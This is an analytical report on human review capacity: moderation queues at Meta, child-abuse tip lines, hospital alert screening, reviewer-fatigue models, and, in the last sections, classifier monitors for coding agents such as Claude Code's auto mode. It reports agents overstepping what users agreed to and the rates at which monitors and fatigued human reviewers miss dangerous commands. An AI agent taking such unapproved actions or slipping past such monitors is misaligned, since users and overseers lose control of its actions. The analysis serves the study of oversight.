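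EFF argues that the lack of appeals left many wrong removals in place. That is likely, but Facebook's main site restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200 the quarter before, even though Gizmodo found no sign that it had processed any appeals in that category. On the press call, Rosen explained this by saying that staff studied users' complaints in aggregate. That method can uncover a faulty rule that has removed half a million posts, but it will probably miss a single video of a war crime that the software mistook for propaganda.

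### Complaints that closed automatically

Facebook was already cutting spending on human review before the pandemic. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported that the company had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019 and had made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the report, these steps made Facebook more dependent on software and made the software look more successful in public statistics.

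The proactive rate is the share of posts a company acts on that its software found before any user reported them. Suppose software finds 80 hateful posts and the company removes another 20 after users complain, for a proactive rate of 80 percent. If the company reviewed only half of those complaints, the rate would rise to 89 percent, even though the software found nothing more and ten hateful posts stayed up.

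Hate-speech removals rose in 2020, and the proactive rate went from 89 to 95 percent. The number of posts that users had reported first stayed at a little over a million a quarter, so the rise in removals was not an artifact of this kind.

Rosen replied to the newspaper that removals were the wrong measure and that prevalence mattered more. He wrote that hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 in every 10,000 views. Prevalence is the better measure because the company estimates it from a sample of what people see, whether or not anyone flagged the posts. But the average can be low even when a small group receives a lot of abuse, and a cut in reviewer hours would leave that group's complaints unread.

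Some complaints never reached a reviewer. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to rule on disputed posts, described one such complaint in a 2024 decision. An Instagram account had posted an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure, and a user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the Board and the Board took up the case.

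In another decision that year, the Board examined a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Eleven users had filed twelve reports about it. Meta's system sent two of those reports to human reviewers, and both reviewers wrongly left the post up. Even a manager tracking the number of open reports would have seen nothing wrong in either case, because reports leave the queue when they time out, just as they do when a reviewer decides them.

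At the press call in 2020, a Bloomberg reporter raised a similar complaint from a civil rights audit, which had found that Facebook used user reports of voter interference only to follow general trends, so moderators tended not to see them. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, replied that people did review posts that users or software had flagged as voter suppression. She didn't say what share of the reports were reviewed.

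### Cross-check and its backlog

Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by prominent users additional reviews before any removal. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that these reviews were meant to prevent "over-enforcement". Meta requested the guidance after the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about the programme. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives unusually precise figures on how the queue worked.

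One part of the programme covered a list of users that included politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. If software or a moderator judged that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team agreed, a more senior team reviewed it, and only the senior team could order its removal. Hard cases could go on to lawyers, public relations staff and the company's leaders, for up to five reviews in all.

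Any reviewer could end the process by finding the post harmless, but if the regional team found it harmful, the other team still had to review it. This biases the process towards leaving posts up. If each team wrongly clears 10 percent of the harmful posts it sees, and their errors are independent, 19 percent of the harmful posts stay up permanently.

Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that most views happen while a post is fresh, so many of these decisions came too late to prevent most of the views. The footballer Neymar once posted intimate images of another person without consent. Meta blamed a backlog for leaving them up for more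 than a day, during which they drew 56 million views.

In 2021 Meta added a second queue, open to posts by anyone. When a post was due for removal, software estimated how likely the decision was to be a mistake and how much a mistake would matter. If the estimate was high enough, the post stayed up while it waited for review. The regional teams reviewed posts by the listed users first and reached this queue only if they had time left, although Meta sometimes gave part of it to outside contractors. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta removed it as originally decided.

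This default had the drawbacks of both leaving posts up and taking them down. Reviewers found that 70 to 80 percent of the posts they reached in this queue broke no rule. If 70 percent of the posts that timed out were also legitimate, then for every 100 of them, Meta removed or covered with a warning 70 legitimate posts, and acted on 30 harmful ones only after the days when most people would have seen them. The real share of legitimate posts was probably somewhat lower, because reviewers were supposed to start with the posts most likely to be legitimate.

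By the earlier rule, with p at 0.3, removing these posts makes sense only if a harmful post would still do at least 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong removal. After several days, fewer posts must meet that condition than at the start. Meta could have used different defaults for different violations, hiding the most serious posts at once and leaving the mild ones up if nobody reviewed them.

The Board recommended that Meta remove or hide severe violations while the additional reviews went on, and that it provide enough reviewers for the posts it selected for those reviews. The Board saw the shortage of reviewers as a choice, since Meta guaranteed a review to the listed users and decided not to pay for the same guarantee for everyone else.

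Meta defended cross-check by citing its overturn rate, the share of posts that later reviewers cleared. For listed users, the rate ranged from 30 to 90 percent. A high rate may mean that the first decisions were poor or that later reviewers were lenient with important people. The Board asked for data on whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, but Meta provided none.

### Meta's change of course in 2025

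In January 2025 Meta changed its policy to leave more posts up. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that software would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would act only after a user reported the post. Kaplan wrote that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta had also started using language models for a second opinion before some removals.

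A few months later the company reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while the prevalence of bullying and of violent content had risen slightly. This is roughly the result to expect from a shift between the two defaults. The change also makes users' reports much more important, and the company's software had been closing some of those reports before anyone read them.

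The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided, and to say so if software made the decision. If a user contests a decision, qualified staff must supervise the response, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. The largest platforms must also publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The law sets no minimum, so a platform can meet this publication requirement and still have too few moderators.

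### One decision for every 38,600 appeals

The Oversight Board is an example of value questions going to a few people. Users can appeal to it after Meta has made its final decision. In the Board's early months, two-thirds of the appeals from users who wanted a post restored were about hate speech.

The Oversight Board says users sent it about 524,000 appeals between October 2020 and June 2021, with the quarterly number rising from 114,000 to 207,000. It selected 21 cases and had decided 11 by the end of June, overturning Facebook eight times. The average case took 74 days to decide and implement, within the 90-day limit. The Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* lists 193,137 appeals and five case decisions that quarter, or one decision for about every 38,600 appeals.

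In the same quarter, the Board published its cross-check opinion, which had taken more than 13 months. Meta was partly to blame for the delay because it took months to answer some of the Board's 74 questions and never answered five.

Meta's decision stands when the Board doesn't take an appeal. The Board reversed Meta in eight of 11 cases, but it selects cases for their difficulty and importance, so this 73 percent rate may not apply to the others. It could estimate how often Meta was wrong in those by also ruling on a random sample, but at five decisions a quarter, 100 cases would take five years.

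The Board can spend weeks on a case, reading public comments and writing out its reasons, whereas a reviewer with 200 posts a day has only minutes for each. It has that time only because it rejects almost all appeals. This is the strictest cap on review in content moderation, but the Board publishes the number of appeals it receives and the number of decisions it makes. A ruling can also affect more than its own case, and the Board attached 52 recommendations to its first 11 rulings. Of the 9,842 public comments it received in that period, 9,666 were about a single case, which concerned Donald Trump's account.

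### Child-abuse tip lines

A platform can remove an image of child sexual abuse without much doubt, but somebody still has to look for the child. American law requires platforms that find such material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to the police. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new way of bundling related reports, and NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in the 2024 reports.

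Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) that police forces had far more reports from this system than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which to take first. Two reports may look alike even though one leads to a man who is abusing a child and the other to someone who forwarded an old picture in outrage. Many platforms leave out details that would help an officer tell them apart. If the police don't get to a report, the picture is usually gone from the platform, but any abuse behind it can continue.

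When platforms skip human review, they add to investigators' work. If a platform doesn't state that an employee has looked at a file, NCMEC generally can't open it, and police often need a search warrant before they can. Reporting a file based on software alone therefore saves a moderator a few seconds, but an investigator may spend hours on paperwork before seeing what the file shows.

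## Can fewer, better-chosen referrals keep review sound?

Police forces with more child-abuse reports than they can investigate would gain a lot from a reliable way to sort them. Supporters of selective referral think most overloaded review teams would too. Several formal models support this view under certain assumptions, and one large hospital system has had nurses screen its alerts for years.

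### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who approves the actions of an AI coding agent. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard refers the others to the reviewer. She is fully reliable until she has reviewed C cases, which is her capacity. After l cases, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

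r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Once the reviewer is over her capacity, each additional case lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until she catches only one in five. The model doesn't include breaks, so she never recovers.

Suppose the reviewer can check 25 cases and the guard refers 100, five of them dangerous. A filter then cuts the list to 40 but drops one of the dangerous cases.

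| Dangerous case | Position among 100 referrals | Chance she catches it | Position among 40 referrals | Chance she catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 90% | 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 50% | 24 | 100% |
| 4 | 70 | 20% | 32 | 86% |
| 5 | 90 | 20% | dropped | 0% |
| Average number caught | | 2.8 | | 3.86 |

The filter drops one dangerous case, but the reviewer still catches about one more than she would without it because she reaches the other four while she is fresh. If the filter dropped two dangerous cases and the other three came at positions 10, 20 and 30, she would catch 2.9, hardly more than with no filter. If it dropped three, she could catch at most two.

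Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
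|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, referring every action lets more dangerous ones through than referring about two-thirds of them. With a capacity of 25, the difference is about 12 of the 83 dangerous actions. Even at the best setting, 42 percent of the dangerous actions get through.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. Nobody has shown that reviewers of agent actions stay perfect for 25 cases and then lose two points per case. Turan says that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The test set is unusual because two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, while nearly all cases in most queues are harmless.

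The curve also relates fatigue only to volume. The hospital studies suggest that a low share of true alerts is at least as harmful as a high volume. In the worked example, the filter raises the share of dangerous cases from 5 to 10 percent, so a real reviewer might benefit more than the formula predicts.

The same curve is also a good argument for hiring more reviewers. If two reviewers with a capacity of 25 split the 100 cases evenly, each is 87 percent reliable on average, and together they catch about 4.35 of the five dangerous cases without any filter. Four reviewers catch all five. Reordering the list would also work if the guard's scores were good enough to put the five dangerous cases near the top. Reordering is possible with a backlog of bank alerts, but not with an agent that must wait for each answer before taking its next step. The simulation therefore supports the claim that 100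 cases are too many for one person, but it doesn't show that a filter is the best remedy.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

Turan's guard keeps the same threshold however many cases are waiting. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule for content moderation in which a longer queue makes the software more reluctant to refer a post. For each type of post, the software estimates r, the harm it should expect per period if it decides alone. It multiplies r by L, the number of periods in which people will view the post, and refers the post if

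β × r × L ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets how much weight the rule gives to mistakes compared with delay. For their main result, Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(K × the longest lifetime), where K is the number of types.

With four types of post that each live for 10,000 periods, β is 0.005. If half the posts of one type do one unit of harm per period and the other half do one unit of good, software that decides alone will be wrong half the time. For that type r is 0.5, and the rule refers posts as long as no more than 25 are waiting. If 95 percent of another type are harmful, the software can remove them all and be wrong only 5 percent of the time, so the rule refers them only while two or fewer are waiting.

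Some such balance is needed, for example, on a platform that receives one post per period and has a reviewer who needs two periods per post on average. If the platform refers nothing, the software makes all its usual mistakes, but if it refers everything, the queue grows by about half a post per period until every new post waits longer than anyone will view it. Lykouris and Weng compare both policies with an ideal one that reviews half the posts immediately. Both policies' shortfall grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under the queue-based rule, the shortfall grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so a lifetime 100 times as long increases it at most about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. They also prove that no fixed rule of this kind can improve on the square root in general.

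The rule often refers different posts from the ones a simple score would pick. Platforms tend to refer posts whose expected net harm is close to zero, because the choice between keeping and removing them is closest. But if every post of some type does only a tiny amount of good or harm, mistakes about it hardly matter. Suppose instead that nine out of ten posts of another type each do 5 units of good and the tenth does 20 units of harm. The software is right to keep this type, since its posts do 2.5 units of good on average, but each post it keeps still carries an expected 2 units of harm. A reviewer who can pick out the harmful posts would prevent that harm.

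This rule refers fewer cases when reviewers are busy, a practice that U.S. Bank's regulators objected to. In the model, this is the right thing to do. But the rule also estimates the harm in the cases it leaves out and refers more of them as soon as the queue shortens, whereas U.S. Bank kept its caps for years and stopped the tests that measured what the caps missed. The rule also takes the number of reviewers as given, so it can help a company make good use of 20 reviewers but can't show that the company needs 70.

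Lykouris and Weng's model assumes that reviewers are always right, so selecting referrals helps only by reducing delay, while in Turan's model it helps only by keeping the reviewer fresh. A real queue would have both benefits, but the two papers' results can't simply be added together.

### How long to spend on one case

A company that can't reduce the number of referrals can still decide how long to spend on each one. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, model a service where someone runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. Each test improves the diagnosis but delays everyone behind that customer. The best policy is to keep testing while the tester's belief about the customer lies within a certain interval, which should shrink as the queue grows.

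In an example with invented figures, a bank analyst with no queue might investigate a payment until she is 95 percent sure either that it is criminal or that it is innocent. With a long queue, she might stop at 75 percent. She would then close a case in a busy week that she would have kept investigating in a quiet one, and both decisions would be correct under the model.

Alizamir and colleagues also find that a tester with a queue should sometimes give a diagnosis that the test results contradict. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that a payment is innocent. She runs a check that is right 80 percent of the time, and it points to a crime. She is now 69 percent sure that the payment is innocent. Without a queue she would check again, but with a long one it may be best to clear the payment and move on. An auditor who later read the file would see an analyst who ignored her only evidence,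 and might well call it rubber-stamping.

Another of their results complicates the advice to refer only doubtful cases. When there is a queue, the interval should be narrower if the two possible diagnoses are hard to choose between at the outset. One likely reason is that the customers still waiting will also need lengthy tests. A filter that removes all the easy cases creates this kind of queue. The reviewer gets fewer cases, but they take longer on average, so a 70 percent cut in cases may save much less than 70 percent of her time.

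People don't follow these policies very well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, a laboratory test of a similar model, found that participants adjusted too little to the length of the queue. They stopped testing too early when it was short and too late when it was long. This made both diagnostic accuracy and congestion worse than they needed to be.

In the experiment, participants with short queues didn't look long enough, whereas supporters of selection expect a shorter queue to make reviewers look more carefully. The experiment was about how people trade accuracy against delay, and it didn't test how attention holds up through a day of false alarms. Still, an organisation that reduces its referrals should check whether its reviewers spend the time gained on the remaining cases.

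### Nurses who screen the alerts at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, owns 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor software uses laboratory results, vital signs and other records to estimate the risk that each patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8 percent.

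*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser Permanente puts the total at more than 16,000 alerts a year, which is about 44 a day across the system, or roughly two per hospital. In the San Francisco intensive-care units described earlier, a single bed produced roughly two audible alarms every quarter of an hour.

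Kaiser does not show the alerts to ward staff, to spare them alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses at a remote site see each alert first and read the patient's chart. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US government health care research agency, they then contact the hospital's rapid-response nurse as needed. That nurse examines the patient and calls the patient's doctor, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care, or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurses follow the case to make sure the hospital meets the programme's standards.

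This took a lot of staff. At the hospitals using the system, rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients, so alerts didn't take them away from other people's care. The remote nurses covered 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals may not be able to afford this. Kaiser therefore hired staff as well as selecting which cases to flag. Doctors also had some time to respond, since the alerts are meant to come up to 12 hours ahead and don't require immediate action.

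Kaiser introduced the system at 19 of the hospitals one by one between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those that didn't yet. They studied 43,949 hospital stays in which the patient's risk reached the threshold. Where the system was running, 15.8 percent of these patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for age, illness and general trends over time, the researchers found a 16 percent lower risk of death (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 22 percent). They estimate that the programme was associated with about 520 fewer deaths a year, with a plausible range of 209 to 831. Mortality did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert, so there is no sign that the extra attention came at their expense.

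The study was not randomised, and the researchers found no consistent changes in treatment that would explain the fall in deaths. They can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause. More importantly for judging the value of selection, the comparison hospitals had no alerts, so the study compares a whole programme (software, remote nurses, rapid-response teams and training) with ordinary care. It can't show how patients would have fared if ward staff had received the same alerts unscreened.

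An earlier study by Bedoya and colleagues, which Escobar and colleagues discuss, examined an automated version of a standard early-warning score that was sent to ward nurses. The nurses largely ignored it, the number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. The contrast with Kaiser fits the argument for screening, but the two programmes also had different scores and resources.

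### Do fewer alerts explain the better results?

Other hospital studies make it harder to credit the low number of alerts. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it installed a system that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid-response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, or from about 19 to 23 per 100 patients. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, or from about 8.1 to 6.5 percent of patients. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, but the result suggests that a team with time to respond can benefit from more referrals.

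Randomised trials have produced mixed results. In one by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar and colleagues call rigorous, patients whose clinicians saw an early-warning alert left hospital sooner, but they were no less likely to die there or to need intensive care. NEJM Journal Watch describes a larger trial of a system that makes predictions from nurses' notes. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. In the units with the system, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others. Both trials tested whether early warnings help, but neither tested whether fewer warnings would help more.

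None of the studies above is a direct test. In such a test, researchers would choose a hospital where doctors already get too many alerts and remove the least useful ones for a randomly chosen group of doctors. They would then compare how that group and the other doctors respond to the alerts that both still receive.

The hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, would be a good place to try it. Removing the allergy alerts for drugs the patient had taken before would cut the daily number from about 278 to 83. Prescribers currently accept about one of those 83. If they began to accept several, that would be good evidence that the useless alerts had been making them miss useful ones.

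The researchers would also have to follow the patients whose alerts were removed. Of the three alerts that prescribers now accept each day, about two are in the group the hospital would remove. Most of those acceptances may have been unnecessary, but a few might have prevented a serious reaction, and the override rate would not show that loss.

### The filter has to recognise the cases that matter

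A reviewer can't catch a dangerous case that the filter has wrongly removed as harmless. By Turan's formula, if dangerous cases are spread evenly through 100 referrals, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 56 percent of them. If she gets only 40 referrals, she catches 94 percent of the dangerous cases that reach her. The filter therefore helps only if it keeps at least 59 percent of the dangerous cases. A filter that picked 40 cases at random would keep 40 percent, so the reviewer would catch fewer dangerous cases than if she reviewed all 100, even though she would be less tired.

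Kaiser's software detects 49 percent of the deteriorations it is meant to predict. The study's percentages also imply that about half the ward patients who died in hospital had never triggered an alert, though many of those deaths may have been unavoidable. Kaiser can tolerate these misses because the alerts supplement ordinary care, and ward nurses still look after patients who trigger no alert. Most filters, including those at banks, have no such backup.

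Turan's guard used a language model to score the harder actions. To catch every dangerous action, it would have had to refer practically all the safe ones too, so at least one dangerous action must have scored about as low as the safest actions. Turan also calculated the share of dangerous actions among those the guard let through, averaged over every level from letting through almost nothing to letting through everything. The guard's average was 0.374, compared with about 0.66 for random scores and about 0.30 for a perfect ranking on the same set. The guard therefore ranked actions fairly well but still couldn't safely release any large group of them. A stronger model lowered the average only to 0.351. Turan deliberately chose hard and deceptive examples, and a guard would do better on ordinary work.

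A filter can also fail to learn about a whole class of cases because it refers too few for any to be reviewed. Lykouris and Weng give an example with two types of post. Half the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful, but the software has no data on videos yet. The videos have short lifetimes, so the rule lets few of them into the queue. Reviewers always work on the type with the longer queue, which is text, and with high probability they never review a video. The software therefore never learns that most videos are harmful, and it keeps them all on the platform.

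They solve this by reserving some reviewer time for learning. When the software's assessment of a type of post is uncertain enough that a ruling could change how it treats later posts of that type, it puts the post in a separate queue, which reviewers serve first. That queue never holds more than one post, so learning can't use up all the reviewers' time. Below-threshold testing at a bank serves much the same purpose. An organisation that relies on selection needs to keep some review capacity for cases its filter wouldn't select.

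All these checks need a correct answer to compare the filter with. Turan argues that when the correct answer becomes known later, as with bank fraud, an organisation should test both the guard and the reviewers against it and use whichever predicts better. The simulation is meant for cases where people disagree about what counts as too risky. To estimate how much they disagree, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

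No people took part, and instructing a model to be cautious or pragmatic partly determines how much its answers will differ, so the figure is weak evidence of how far human reviewers would disagree. But it illustrates a problem for anyone who builds a filter. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A filter that suited the pragmatic reviewer would let through at least 42 actions that the cautious reviewer wanted to see, and later events might not show which reviewer was right.

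For value questions, the builder has to decide whose sense of importance the filter should follow. In the estate example, the software might treat the sale of the house as a routine matter of getting the best price and never refer it to anyone. The son who lives there would say the filter had missed the one case that mattered, while his sister might say it had worked.

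## Should routine approvals pass from people to a model? Evidence from coding agents

Even a good filter leaves some cases for a person to decide. In 2026 the makers of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on a programmer's computer) began giving most of those decisions to a second model. They have published figures on how well that model performs, and Anthropic has compared it directly with people.

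### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent reads and edits files and runs commands, some of which can install software, delete folders or upload data. In the original design, it waits for her approval before each edit or command. This is safe by default, but the work stops until she answers.

Most approval prompts tell the user very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that real products typically show a raw command on a single line, the design that gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper found that problems with user review contributed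 to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent. By June, about half of terminal users had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

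Like a high override rate in a hospital, a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped looking, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust.

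### How the model decides

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is called auto mode. It doesn't check harmless actions, such as reading a file, or edits to files inside the project. A language model classifier checks everything else. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision.

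The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
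| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses more real cases. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

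In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

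If one action in 1,000 overreaches, 10,000 actions include 10 bad ones. The classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, a precision of roughly 17 percent. Each refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer route, so the false alarms make less work for people than they would if someone had to examine every block. The user learns of a refusal only if the agent asks her, or after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

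OpenAI built a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. A separate reviewer agent decides whether to approve each request and gives a reason, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of these requests in a sample of the company's own traffic from March 2026. Of all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93 percent went ahead. These figures imply that about 8 percent of actions needed approval. OpenAI reports that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

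At these rates, if a company's agents took a million actions a day, about 78,000 would need approval. Reviewing them all would take over 1,000 people at the earlier rate of 72 cases per reviewer, but ten people could examine the roughly 700 refusals. These figures cover only requests for permission, and a laboratory's separate safety monitoring may send its staff many more or many fewer flags.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

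Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

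The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

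A model can replace a reviewer with little loss if the reviewer rarely catches what the model misses. Here the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of them. Requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, but it would have meant a prompt for every action.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, catching about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. If the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester, this is good evidence of approval fatigue. If not, the people who answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster. Either way, Turan's simulation looks optimistic in assuming that a reviewer catches everything when fresh and never less than 20 percent.

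### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it benefits when the agent can work longer without a person. It says that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Small design choices are unlikely to produce a gap of 75 percentage points. However, the classifier's score depends on which commands the study planted, and the classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, catching 83 percent.

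The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a command that would delete their customer database, and they know which folders matter. Real users therefore probably stop more than 13.6 percent, although they may also be in more of a hurry.

Dangerous commands were rare, as they are in real use. In the laboratory searches described earlier, volunteers missed 30 percent of the targets when one picture in a hundred contained one. These testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The volunteers only had to search, whereas the testers were trying to code and the prompts interrupted them.

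The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so it was easy to tell which decisions were right. The study therefore barely tests the classifier's known weakness, working out what the user has agreed to, and it tests questions of value even less.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users picked their own mode, and people with riskier work may have kept manual approval on. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

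People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for another group, and the third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence.

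The group with standing rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who approved each action (20.1 percentage points more) and about 54 percent for the model (14.5 points more). The difference between the people who approved each action and the model is too small to mean much in a study of this size, and it is far smaller than the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

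Human reviewers in Yan's study worked under much easier conditions. They answered 18 prompts instead of dozens, and 39 percent of the actions were bad. They had also just practised on examples, and the prompts described actions in words they could follow. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these conditions mattered most. Together they suggest that the 1,053 testers' results depend heavily on the kind of prompt they saw, and that a company could improve human review by changing the prompts.

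The standing rules did badly because people usually put off the decision. They could allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users approved 133 when asked.

Anthropic's experiment leaves out a middle course, in which the classifier screens commands and a person decides whether to allow the ones it would block. In the example above, the reviewer would see about 48 prompts for every 10,000 actions, eight of them serious. That is a much better list than the testers had, and the hospital evidence suggests she would read it more carefully. She could also allow the harmless actions the classifier flagged by mistake, but she could not stop the two bad actions it let through.

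### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another setting kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch. Large organisations and customers who reach the agent through cloud providers still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended the default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

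Under the default settings, an unanswered prompt used to stop the agent, but with this change an action goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it, even if the user isn't paying attention. The classifier is clearly an improvement for the quarter of sessions that used to run with no checks. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who read every command, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

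### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also write a plan before it starts and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39 percent of these plans and 3 percent of individual requests, although the same people presumably review both.

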